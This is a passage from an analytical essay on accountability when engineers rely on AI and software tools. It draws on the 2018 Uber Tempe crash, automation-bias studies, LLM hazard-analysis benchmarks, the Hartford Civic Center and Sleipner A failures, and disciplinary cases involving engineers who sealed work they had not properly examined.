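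A pilot is a closer parallel to an engineer who seals a design. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, even though software controls most of a modern flight. Elish points out that, under its certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot is recognised as having failed. An AI vendor that tells engineers to check every output creates a similar situation, because any error that reaches the building site then looks like an engineer's failure to check.

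### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The system didn't recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian because she wasn't at a crosswalk, and Uber hadn't designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). Reports by Smart Cities Dive and in *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, give the sequence:

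1. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly changed its classification of her and restarted its tracking each time, so it couldn't predict her path.
2. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object.
3. At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency steering and braking because these were known to behave erratically.
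4. At about 0.2 seconds, it alerted the operator, who grabbed the wheel.

At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 12 feet in 0.2 seconds, so the alert came too late for anyone to act on. The operator could have seen Herzberg without an alert, because the road was dry and had street lighting. But the operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber had made her job harder. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber's software also disabled the Volvo's own safety features whenever it was driving. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which suggests that much of the control lay with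 its developers.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

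Only the operator was prosecuted. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault, but he did not rule out charging the operator. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes her as a moral crumple zone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

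The description is only partly right. The operator could have watched the road, as her job required, so it was fair to blame her for something. But people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, as Kroll and colleagues point out, and Uber could have designed the tests with that in mind. If there was an injustice, it was less that the operator was charged than that those who had disabled the brakes and removed the second operator faced no comparable consequences.

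### What meaningful control requires

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain what control requires if having a person at the wheel isn't enough. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but also apply it to self-driving cars. They argue that a person "in the loop" who merely presses a button when a light comes on doesn't have control. They set two necessary conditions for control.

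The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its surroundings. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained snow. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A tool for retaining walls could fail in the same way. If most of the soft-clay sites in its training data were in cities, it might recommend thicker walls for cities rather than for soft clay, and then undersize a wall on soft clay in the countryside.

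The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be someone who can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and who also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how a responsibility gap can open when these two kinds of understanding are split between people. In their example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

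An engineering firm and its vendor can easily end up in this position. The vendor knows that its tool is unreliable on soft clay but expects engineers to check the results. The engineer accepts responsibility for the wall but doesn't know about the tool's weakness. Even if both are conscientious, nobody satisfies the tracing condition. A warning from the vendor would solve this problem if the engineer read it and had time to act on it.

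A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for deciding to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly expect pilots to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. They add that designers must make such checks possible. An engineer who joins a project knowing that every review will last ten minutes has likewise made an important choice before the first analysis arrives.

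### Whether there is a gap at all

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that Matthias's gap exists. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technology. People already respond to harm in different ways, such as demanding an explanation, an apology or a repair, and if one response doesn't suit a case, another may.

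A related reply is that anyone who lets a machine act for them accepts responsibility before it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own example of a coin toss supports this. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result will be random and can't blame the coin. Likewise, an engineer who chooses to rely on a tool with unpredictable errors accepts the risk of those errors.

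These replies answer Matthias well, because they show that people can be responsible for outcomes they couldn't predict. They are much weaker against Elish, who never claims that nobody is responsible. If a firm orders its engineers to use a tool, the firm has chosen to take the risk, and blaming the engineer who signs would be an example of the misplaced blame she describes.

Defenders of the licensing system can also argue that professionals have long answered for other people's work. A ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while he is asleep, and a chief engineer answers for calculations that someone else performed. Engineers who seal the drawings of a skyscraper do not recalculate every beam. They accept this responsibility voluntarily and are paid for it.

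This arrangement is a strong answer to the problem of many hands because it settles in advance who will be accountable, much as Thompson recommends. But professions have attached conditions to it, such as the knowledge and authority that responsible charge requires. The tradition therefore supports holding an engineer accountable for an AI recommendation when the engineer has real control, but gives little support to a firm that wants only the engineer's signature.

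### Refusing to sign

An engineer can also refuse to sign, which is the best reply to the ten-minute case. The operator in Tempe had only seconds, but a warehouse that has not been built can usually wait a day. The engineer may not control the tool or the schedule, but does control the approval. Accepting "I had no time" as a complete excuse would also reward engineers for never asking for more time.

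The power to refuse counts for less if the manager can take the drawing to a more willing colleague. Kroll and colleagues observe that permission to raise a concern doesn't prevent the outcome unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. Refusal can also become what Faas and colleagues call a pseudo-choice, an option that exists but can't resolve the situation. People in their drone-oversight experiment rarely took that option. Refusal is close to a pseudo-choice for an engineer who would have to refuse 20 analyses a week and would soon lose the job for doing so.

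This reply also does not help when the engineer has no reason to refuse. Suppose the engineer spends four hours on the warehouse and makes every check a prudent engineer would, but misses a fault that only the vendor knew about. The engineer was free to reject the analysis, but lacked the knowledge that would have justified rejecting it. In this case the argument from control succeeds, and blaming the engineer would be unfair.

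### Unfair blame and the duty to answer

It doesn't follow that no one should be answerable. Blame implies that a person did wrong, so it requires both causal influence and knowledge, but a duty to explain requires much less. The engineer who spent four hours can describe which checks they made, why those checks seemed sufficient and what the vendor had told them. That explanation may clear the engineer and lead the investigator to the vendor. If nobody had to give it, the fault might stay in the tool and affect the next warehouse.

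Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap he describes look wider than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. A court can therefore order a company to compensate an injured worker even if nobody there deserves punishment.

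Accountability also includes bearing consequences, which should depend on how much control the person had. It is reasonable to expect even a blameless engineer to help correct the design and warn the client. Taking away that engineer's licence would be unjust, but it might be right for one who knowingly signed an unchecked analysis. The manager who allowed ten minutes should face consequences too.

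Sometimes nobody at a firm has the knowledge, time and authority to justify an AI recommendation. If this lack of control excused everyone, firms would have a reason to keep their staff ignorant. But a director who knows of the problem can still decide not to use the recommendation, and should answer for letting it go to the building site anyway.

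## Whether reviewing a recommendation gives an engineer real control

An engineer can have the time, knowledge and authority to refuse a bad recommendation and still approve it, because people check differently once they have seen an answer. The four positions on ownership first disagree about how strong this effect is. If a competent review catches most errors, the approving engineer controls the decision and can fairly own it. If it misses most of them, the engineer has sealed a decision without having real control over it, and the firm that arranged the review bears more of the responsibility.

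### How often people follow wrong advice

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) credits a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey with establishing that automation bias comes from how attention works rather than from carelessness. If so, changing what reviewers see and when they see it will achieve more than telling them to be more careful.

The bias persists with newer AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Correcting an error also takes extra effort in engineering review. An engineer can approve a frame analysis with one signature, but correcting a support condition means rerunning the analysis and checking every member.

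Many of the experiments used people with no stake in the answer, which may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that several studies that found strong bias paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies in the survey that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

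Other comparisons also favour trained people, though less decisively. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy case, the odds of following it were about 61% lower for West Point participants than for the public, after adjusting for factors such as trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants made decisions about teaching. When the AI showed only a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time on average and the lay participants 76%. When it gave written reasoning instead, the two groups did not differ significantly. This is worrying for engineers because language models readily produce written reasoning.

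The closest parallel to an engineer's check is probably *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold after seeing its advice. These switches corrected 29 wrong judgments and made 38 correct judgments wrong. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias, which is 38 divided by 560. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it, so experts must have abandoned correct judgments more than 7% of the time when the AI contradicted them.

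Time pressure did not change that 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger. By analogy, an engineer with ten minutes might not give in to a tool's recommendation more often than one with an hour, but might end up further from the right answer. The pathology figures are descriptive, and the experts had formed their own estimates before the AI gave one, an advantage many engineers lack.

None of these participants were engineers reviewing designs. An engineer has more to lose than a paid online worker, which should encourage careful checking, but a missing load is harder to see than a wrong label. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model with a narrow task may omit a safety-critical signal that it would otherwise have reported, and that high test scores make users less likely to notice the omission. For example, a tool asked to check beam sizes might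 not mention a blocked fire exit on the same drawing.

Better interfaces can help engineers review recommendations. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people became better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones when the system displayed its confidence or asked them questions. But a confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. A tool that reports 95% confidence in a fabricated code clause would make the review worse.

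### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

Those who think the approving engineer owns the decision can reply that engineers will check properly because they could lose their licences. An experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, gives this some support. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect the size of the bias.

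It matters, though, what the reviewer is accountable for. A licensing board asks whether the engineer controlled the work, but it may never contact the engineer. The engineer's manager checks in every week and may ask only how many drawings the engineer released.

Accountability could also encourage engineers to agree with the tool. If lawyers start to ask why a firm did not use AI, as some of the ACEC Research Institute's interviewees expected, an engineer who wrongly overrules the software will find the decision harder to defend in court than one who wrongly accepts its recommendation.

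### Ten drone emergencies

Faas and colleagues tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when a tool narrows their choices. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight. An alarm announced an emergency, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six and others from four, two or one.

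In the first nine rounds, the AI was never wrong and the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant had experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants with a single action decided more accurately and more quickly than everyone else. Their better accuracy is unsurprising, because the AI had already picked the right answer and they only had to approve it. More surprisingly, there was no significant difference between participants with two, four and six actions, even though the four options removed to get from six to two were all bad.

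Participants with one action also felt less responsible for the crash, and felt that they had less influence over it and understood it less. Responsibility again did not differ significantly between those with two, four and six actions. The participants with one action did not blame the developer more. The paper's abstract reports that they did not judge the AI differently either, but its results section reports a significant difference. Some of the responsibility that the overseers no longer felt seems not to have been assigned to anyone else.

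A firm that offers its engineers two options and calls the result oversight may be giving them only a pseudo-choice, which Faas and colleagues warn against. In the tenth round, none of the actions could have saved the drone, yet people with two or more felt more responsible than people with one. Having a choice seems to have influenced their answers more than whether any action worked, although crashes in earlier rounds may also have had an effect. Similarly, an engineer choosing between two foundation designs that the same tool calculated for the wrong soil could feel in charge.

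The experiment is limited because its participants were lay people in a simulation where a crash hurt no one. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible participants felt, not how responsible they were, and did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone. The experiment also can't show how often people catch a tool's mistakes, because the tool made none for nine rounds.

### The competence shadow

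Siddique, an independent researcher in Canada, has tried to calculate the value of a review in hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone. He defines quality as the share of all real hazards on the final list, and assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of them and an AI tool 65%. He then compares four ways of combining the two.

| Arrangement | How it works | Siddique's result |
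|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 0.68 |
| Independent | Engineers and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results | 0.88 |
| AI for auxiliary tasks | Engineers do all the reasoning about hazards, and the AI formats and cross-references it | 0.84 |
| Engineer first | An engineer completes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 0.90 |

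The AI-first result is the striking one, because an engineer and a tool together find fewer hazards than the engineer would have found alone. Siddique attributes this to a "competence shadow", meaning that the AI's draft narrows what the engineer thinks to look for. He gives each of four effects a number:

1. The draft frames the problem, so the engineer can readily think of only 80% of the possible hazards.
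2. The engineer spends 70% of the effort checking what the AI found, which leaves 30% for finding what it missed.
3. The engineer keeps only 70% of the hazards that the AI did not list, because its silence causes self-doubt.
4. Management sees how fast the AI is and cuts the time for the analysis by 40%, which leaves 60%.

Siddique multiplies these effects together. With *a* for the AI's share of the hazards and *h* for the engineer's, the formula for one reviewer is

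quality = *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × *h*

Suppose the AI finds 65 of 100 hazards. A reviewer unaffected by the shadow would find 85% of the 35 it missed, or about 30, so the final list would contain about 95. Under Siddique's assumptions, the reviewer finds only 3, so the list contains 68.

Most of the loss comes from the second effect, the shift of effort towards checking, which lowers the result from 0.89 to 0.72. Framing lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.89. Restoring all the lost time would raise the final figure only from 0.68 to 0.70. This suggests that a longer review would do little good if the engineer spent the extra hours rereading the AI's list. Siddique says that time pressure also strengthens the other effects, but his formula leaves that out, so it probably understates the value of time.

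Siddique chose these illustrative numbers as plausible given research on automation bias, and he says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. He also says that his qualitative conclusions hold for a wide range of values, which is partly true. If each effect were only a 10% reduction, the AI-first result would still be 0.845, just below the result for the engineer alone. But with an AI that found 80% of the hazards, the same reductions would give 0.91. So his formula doesn't support his claim that the outcome depends entirely on how people use a tool and not on how capable it is.

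The paper also contains an arithmetic mistake that favours AI-first review. It gives 74% as the minimum share of hazards the AI must find for this arrangement to match an engineer working alone, but its formula gives about 84% with the same numbers. If the AI found 74% of the hazards, the final list would contain only 76% of them.

The figure of 0.88 for independent work isn't directly comparable with the baseline of 0.85, because the first assumes three engineers and the second assumes one. With one engineer, the formula gives about 0.84, slightly worse than without the AI. Without the AI, and with the other assumptions unchanged, three engineers still reach about 0.88, so nearly all the benefit comes from adding two engineers.

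With one engineer, the engineer-first arrangement does better because the engineer can think before the AI's draft narrows their thinking, and the AI then adds some of what they missed. But the formula applies only if the engineer still gets the usual time. If a shorter schedule reduced the engineer's own share from 85% to below 78%, the combined result would fall below the baseline here too.

Siddique's model also assumes that reviewers never delete a real hazard the AI found, and it doesn't count false hazards. It is useful because it shows which quantities matter. The case against AI-first review depends on how many hazards a reviewer can still find after the AI has missed them. If further studies confirmed his pessimism, responsibility would shift towards the firm, because managers usually decide whether the engineer or the tool goes first.

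### How good the AI's hazard analyses are

Siddique's figure of 65% for the AI is also an assumption, and published tests don't provide a measurement to replace it. Most of them measure how much of the AI's output is correct, but his formula uses the share of real hazards that the AI lists, and an entirely correct list could still omit a fatal hazard.

Many of the results Siddique cites come from old models. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers, the figure Siddique quotes, but also something incorrect in 59%. One incorrect answer was that the valve letting water into the tank had no effect on the temperature of the water leaving it. As the heater became more complicated, incorrect text rose from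 11% of the words to 36%. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied ChatGPT to an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system, and concluded that using it without human intervention may be inadequate.

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams used ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to assess the risks of six consumer products, including hammers and fire extinguishers. Thirteen product-safety experts made 24 assessments of the output. They rated the completeness of the list of possible failures good or better in 79% of these assessments, but rated the likelihood scores poor or fair in 70%. One expert noticed that the fire extinguisher analysis left out the pressure vessel, which is so critical that an outside party must inspect it regularly. A reviewer who checked the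 AI's list item by item would not have been prompted to think of it.

Later models were still unreliable. Siddique reports a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the dangerous control actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026; Siddique cites it under the wrong authors) gave four models, including GPT-4o, a drawing of a process plant. A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, examines what would happen if, for example, a flow or pressure departed from the design. The models' HAZOP worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were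 valid. An engineer who judged the worksheets by how professional they looked would have been badly misled.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), the newest large test, collected 3,000 hazard cases from industrial car projects and tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5. All the cases concern a car that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. Engineers had rated how severe the harm would be in each case, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Those ratings determine an official safety level, which runs from A to D, or QM if ordinary quality management is enough.

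The models were almost perfect at identifying who would be in danger, but the best model scored 0.261 for the safety level on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but classify risk poorly. Calling the descriptions plausible seems generous, since no model scored above 0.200 out of 1 for reproducing the experts' chain of causes.

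The most dangerous mistake is rating a serious hazard as QM, because engineers may then design no special protection against it. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models made this mistake on 14.9% of the hazards rated A to C. When Wu and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0%. Firms often ask for such reasoning to give reviewers something to check, but here it accompanied worse ratings.

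Stronger models do help with some tasks. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a hazard-analysis tool and had it analyse its own design. With a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8, the tool recovered 18 of the 21 principles they had written for the quality of its analyses, against 12 with a weaker pair. The tool also creates a blank for every combination of controller, action and type of error, which the model must fill in or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination without explanation, but not from leaving a controller out of the system. Across models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 dangerous control actions per system. Tetteh and colleagues did not compare these lists with an expert's, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the length of a list whether it was complete.

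### When review adds little or makes things worse

The opposing argument is that this evidence will soon be outdated because, as tools improve, reviewers will find fewer mistakes to correct and have more chances to spoil a correct answer. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, the journal version of Qi and colleagues' study, already states that with careful design ChatGPT has the potential to outperform human experts. Siddique's formula also supports this argument. If the AI found 90% of the hazards, AI-first review would find 91%, more than the engineer alone, but the reviewer would contribute less than one hazard in 100.

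Review can even lower accuracy. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 980 are right. A reviewer catches half of the 20 bad ones but also overturns 2% of the good ones, so the review removes 10 errors and introduces about 20. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which teams of people and AI frequently did worse than the AI alone, and attributes this to people following the AI too readily. The teams must also have rejected some good advice, because someone who always followed the AI would do as well as it did.

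In engineering, though, the two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful. Rejecting a sound beam usually means a day's delay or some extra steel, while accepting a weak one may kill somebody. In the example above, review is worthwhile if a missed error does more than twice the harm of a false rejection, which it nearly always would in structural work. The opposing case is stronger for repetitive tasks with known answers, where a firm can show how accurate the tool is, than for hazard analysis, where Wu and colleagues' results suggest a competent reviewer would find plenty to correct.

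Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all where the human adds nothing to performance and feels less responsible. A firm that dropped the reviewer would still need a decision owner to decide that the tool was good enough to run unchecked and to justify that choice. That person would probably be a director or head of engineering rather than a project engineer.

### What would settle the question

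Both sides make claims about quantities that researchers could measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so a study must judge each case separately. For engineering, it is just as important to measure how many of the problems the AI failed to mention are found by the reviewer.

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers work under each of his four arrangements. A good study would randomly assign practising engineers to work alone, review the AI's draft, or finish their own analysis before seeing it. It would use real projects whose faults investigators already know, and would also score the AI's draft without any review. In his example, the AI misses 35 of 100 hazards, and a reviewer must find 20 of those 35 to match an engineer working alone. If reviewers typically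 found 3, as he assumes, an engineer who signed after an AI-first review could hardly claim to control the result, but the traditional view would look much stronger if they found 25.

The same study could test whether the form of the review matters. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* argues that a single broad request often produces output that is inconsistently structured and hard to trace, and favours a process led by engineers, with checkpoints. That sounds sensible, but engineers could approve each checkpoint as automatically as they might approve a finished draft.

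A firm can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors without waiting for researchers. It can plant known errors in AI drafts, record how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anything leaves the office. A precise estimate would take a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers caught 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, whereas catching 140 of 200 would narrow the range to about 63% to 76%.

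Testing reviewers with planted errors can overstate how well they catch mistakes, because people look harder when they expect to find something. The firm should keep planted errors rare and mix them into ordinary work. It should also give reviewers only as much time as they normally get, since the catch rate in four-hour reviews is weak evidence of how many errors ten-minute reviews would catch.

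## Who was held answerable when engineers relied on faulty software

The four positions also differ on who answers for a decision after a failure, even when a licensing rule names its owner. Engineers relied on computer analysis long before machine-learning models were available, so some of the evidence is decades old. Two well-documented cases are the failures of the Hartford Civic Center roof in Connecticut and the base of the Sleipner A gas platform in Norway. In both, the program appears to have calculated correctly from a poor description of the structure, and the engineers trusted the result.

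### The roof of the Hartford Civic Center

The Hartford arena had a space frame roof, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars measuring about 90 by 110 metres. According to Decatur Professional Development's *6 Hours from Catastrophe* (2018), a commercial course for engineers, the city agreed to the use of a newly available analysis program because it was expected to save money by letting the designers remove unnecessary redundancy, the spare strength that lets a structure survive when one part fails.

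Builders assembled the frame on the ground and had lifted it into place by January 1973. It collapsed under snow early on January 18, 1978. The arena was empty, but about 5,000 people had been watching basketball there six hours earlier.

According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020), the designers had analysed only a simplified model of the frame, which hid its weak areas. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* reports that they assumed the frame weighed 18 pounds per square foot, but it weighed 23. The outer top bars on the east and west faces were overloaded by 852%, and those on the north and south faces by 213%. Overloaded bars buckled and passed their load to other bars, which buckled in turn.

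The construction manager had also changed the roofing material, which added 20% to the permanent load. This doesn't seem to excuse the designers, even partly, because according to UNC Charlotte, the total load on the day of the collapse, including the snow, was less than the roof's design load.

The problems with the roof were visible without advanced software. During construction, the inspection agency told the engineers that the roof was sagging too much, and the measured deflection was twice what the computer had predicted. The contractor fitting the panels then found the frame so distorted that the support brackets didn't line up. The designers again expressed no concern, according to Engineers Ireland's *Computers and engineering failure*, so the contractor cut or extended the brackets to fit. Members of the public later complained about the visible sagging. The city asked the designers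 about it, and they defended their design.

An independent analysis at any time in those five years would probably have exposed the overloaded bars. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* reports that the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates found the problem after the collapse and concluded that the roof had begun to fail as soon as it was complete. The duty to investigate lay mainly with the designers, who had made the prediction and received the warnings. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) attributes much of the failure to overconfidence in computer results. The city also made a mistake by asking the designers to judge their own work, and it appointed an outside panel only after the roof had fallen.

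The only available figure for what the collapse cost the parties comes from CR4, an engineering blog, which mentions six years and $25 million in settlements. It isn't clear how much the designers, the construction manager or their insurers paid, or whether any licensing board disciplined an engineer.

### The base of Sleipner A

On August 23, 1991, Norwegian Contractors had almost submerged the Sleipner A base, a concrete structure it had built for Norway's state oil company, Statoil, in a fjord near Stavanger for final pressure tests. People on board heard a loud bang from inside, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*. Within minutes the base sank in 230 metres of water. Oil & Gas Journal's *SUBSTRUCTURE SINKING MAY DELAY SLEIPNER GAS* (1991) put its value at 1.3 billion kroner, or $194 million.

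The base had 24 cells, each 12 metres across. The cells met at triangular concrete frames called tricells, and a wall of one tricell gave way. The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF traced the failure to an inaccurate finite element model, which engineers had run in a popular program called NASTRAN. The model underestimated shear, the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, by 47%.

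Because the calculated shear was so low, the designers left stirrups, steel loops that resist shear, out of the wall that failed. The tricell failed at a depth of 65 metres. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM*, it could have resisted about 20 metres more water with one small change, either continuing the stirrups higher up the wall or making certain steel bars about half a metre longer.

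A hand calculation should have caught the error. A wall that holds back water transfers roughly half the load to each end. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater exerts a force of about 650 kilonewtons on each square metre. If the wall spans, say, 4 metres, each end of a strip one metre high must resist about 1,300 kilonewtons. An engineer who compared that with the 690 kilonewtons in the computer results would have known that one of the figures was wrong.

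According to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS*, Statoil's investigators also found that the designers had detailed the reinforcement badly and had given the tricell joint the same shear reinforcement as the ordinary walls instead of designing it separately. Ivar (1997), in a paper for SINTEF, called for engineers to coordinate their preliminary designs better with the full computer analysis, and for commercial programs to warn users automatically about the risk of errors. Such warnings would give the software's vendor a small part in preventing errors.

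The duty to check fell mostly on Norwegian Contractors, which did the main analysis in-house. The company's own inquiry also blamed the undersized connections and the finite element errors. Its later tests of eight full-scale sections confirmed these causes, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). It is unclear who finally bore the loss or whether any engineer was disciplined.

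Neither failure gives much reason to blame a software vendor. A more careful finite element analysis of Sleipner A after the accident predicted failure at 62 metres, very close to the actual depth, so the method worked when engineers used it well. The engineers made the errors at Hartford and Sleipner, but if an AI tool had simplified the frame or divided the wall into elements by itself, its vendor would have contributed to them. The hand calculation would still catch the mistake, and the engineer would still be expected to do it.

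### Recent cases before boards and courts

A limited search of cases from 2025 and 2026 found no licensing board that had disciplined an engineer over AI-assisted work, and no court that had rejected a licensed engineer's expert report because of AI errors. No decided negligence claim over an AI-informed engineering design turned up either, although a thorough search of court records might find one. NSPE's Case 24-2 doesn't show who was held answerable in practice, because it is an advisory opinion about a hypothetical engineer.

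It may be too early for such cases. The Hartford roof stood for five years, and the settlements took another six. On the same timetable, if a roof completed in 2025 with the help of an AI tool failed, the last settlement would come in about 2036.

Boards do discipline engineers for related failures, though many of these cases are minor. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* lists fines of $300 and $600 for sealing projects with a lapsed licence, and $1,500 for failing to meet continuing education requirements. But two cases that did not involve AI are directly relevant to engineers who seal work they have not properly examined.

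The better documented case is from British Columbia. Peter Kovacik, an engineer, sealed a report recommending a set of anchor stools, which hold up construction cranes, although they were unfit for service and the repairs to their welds were unfinished. He had relied on a FaceTime call and a later report from two people who weren't professional engineers. In June 2024 a panel of the provincial regulator found unprofessional conduct, and in February 2026 the province's Supreme Court upheld the decision, according to Castanet's *Court upholds discipline of B.C. engineer who approved faulty crane foundation*. The article doesn't give the penalty, and Kovacik said he might still appeal.

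An engineer who seals an AI tool's inspection report without examining the welds would be in a similar position to Kovacik. In Kovacik's case, another engineer, Ryan Stewart, had already found defects in the stools' welds and declined to certify them. He testified that the owner then told him Kovacik's firm had approved the stools. Stewart's refusal protected his own licence but didn't stop the owner from getting a seal elsewhere.

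In the US Virgin Islands, an engineer named Nadal let a man named Callwood put Nadal's seal on land surveys. Nadal had no surveyor's licence, had taken no part in the surveys and had never visited the properties. A student had generated the seal by computer, with Nadal's name misspelled, and Callwood used it in his standard drawings. Callwood told the engineering board that "everyone does it". The board suspended licences over the arrangement, according to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*.

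The closest court decision on engineering evidence and AI came in a lawsuit over a splitting maul. Joseph Ferlito sued the retailer Harbor Freight in federal court in New York, claiming that his maul had a defective design. His expert, Mark Lehnert, had decades of experience in product design and engineering management but no engineering degree, according to Midpage's *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*. After finishing his report, Lehnert asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to a handle, and its answer matched his own.

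Harbor Freight asked the court to exclude Lehnert's evidence, partly for this reason. Judge Brown refused in April 2025, in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, and imposed no sanction. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* explains that he saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired Lehnert's judgment, because Lehnert had used it only to confirm an opinion he had already written down. Brown was concerned about experts who "abdicate their independent judgment" and accept ready-made answers, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Intellectual Property Expert’s Opinion as to a Safer Design*.

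The order of the work mattered to Brown, as it does in Siddique's model of hazard analysis. But Brown ruled only on whether a jury could hear Lehnert's testimony, not on whether the axe was defective or whether ChatGPT was right about handles.

Some tribunals set stricter rules in advance. NCAT, the New South Wales tribunal that hears building disputes, requires experts to get its permission before using generative AI to write the content of their reports. An engineer who asked a language model to draft a report on cracked walls without that permission could break the rule even if every sentence was correct.

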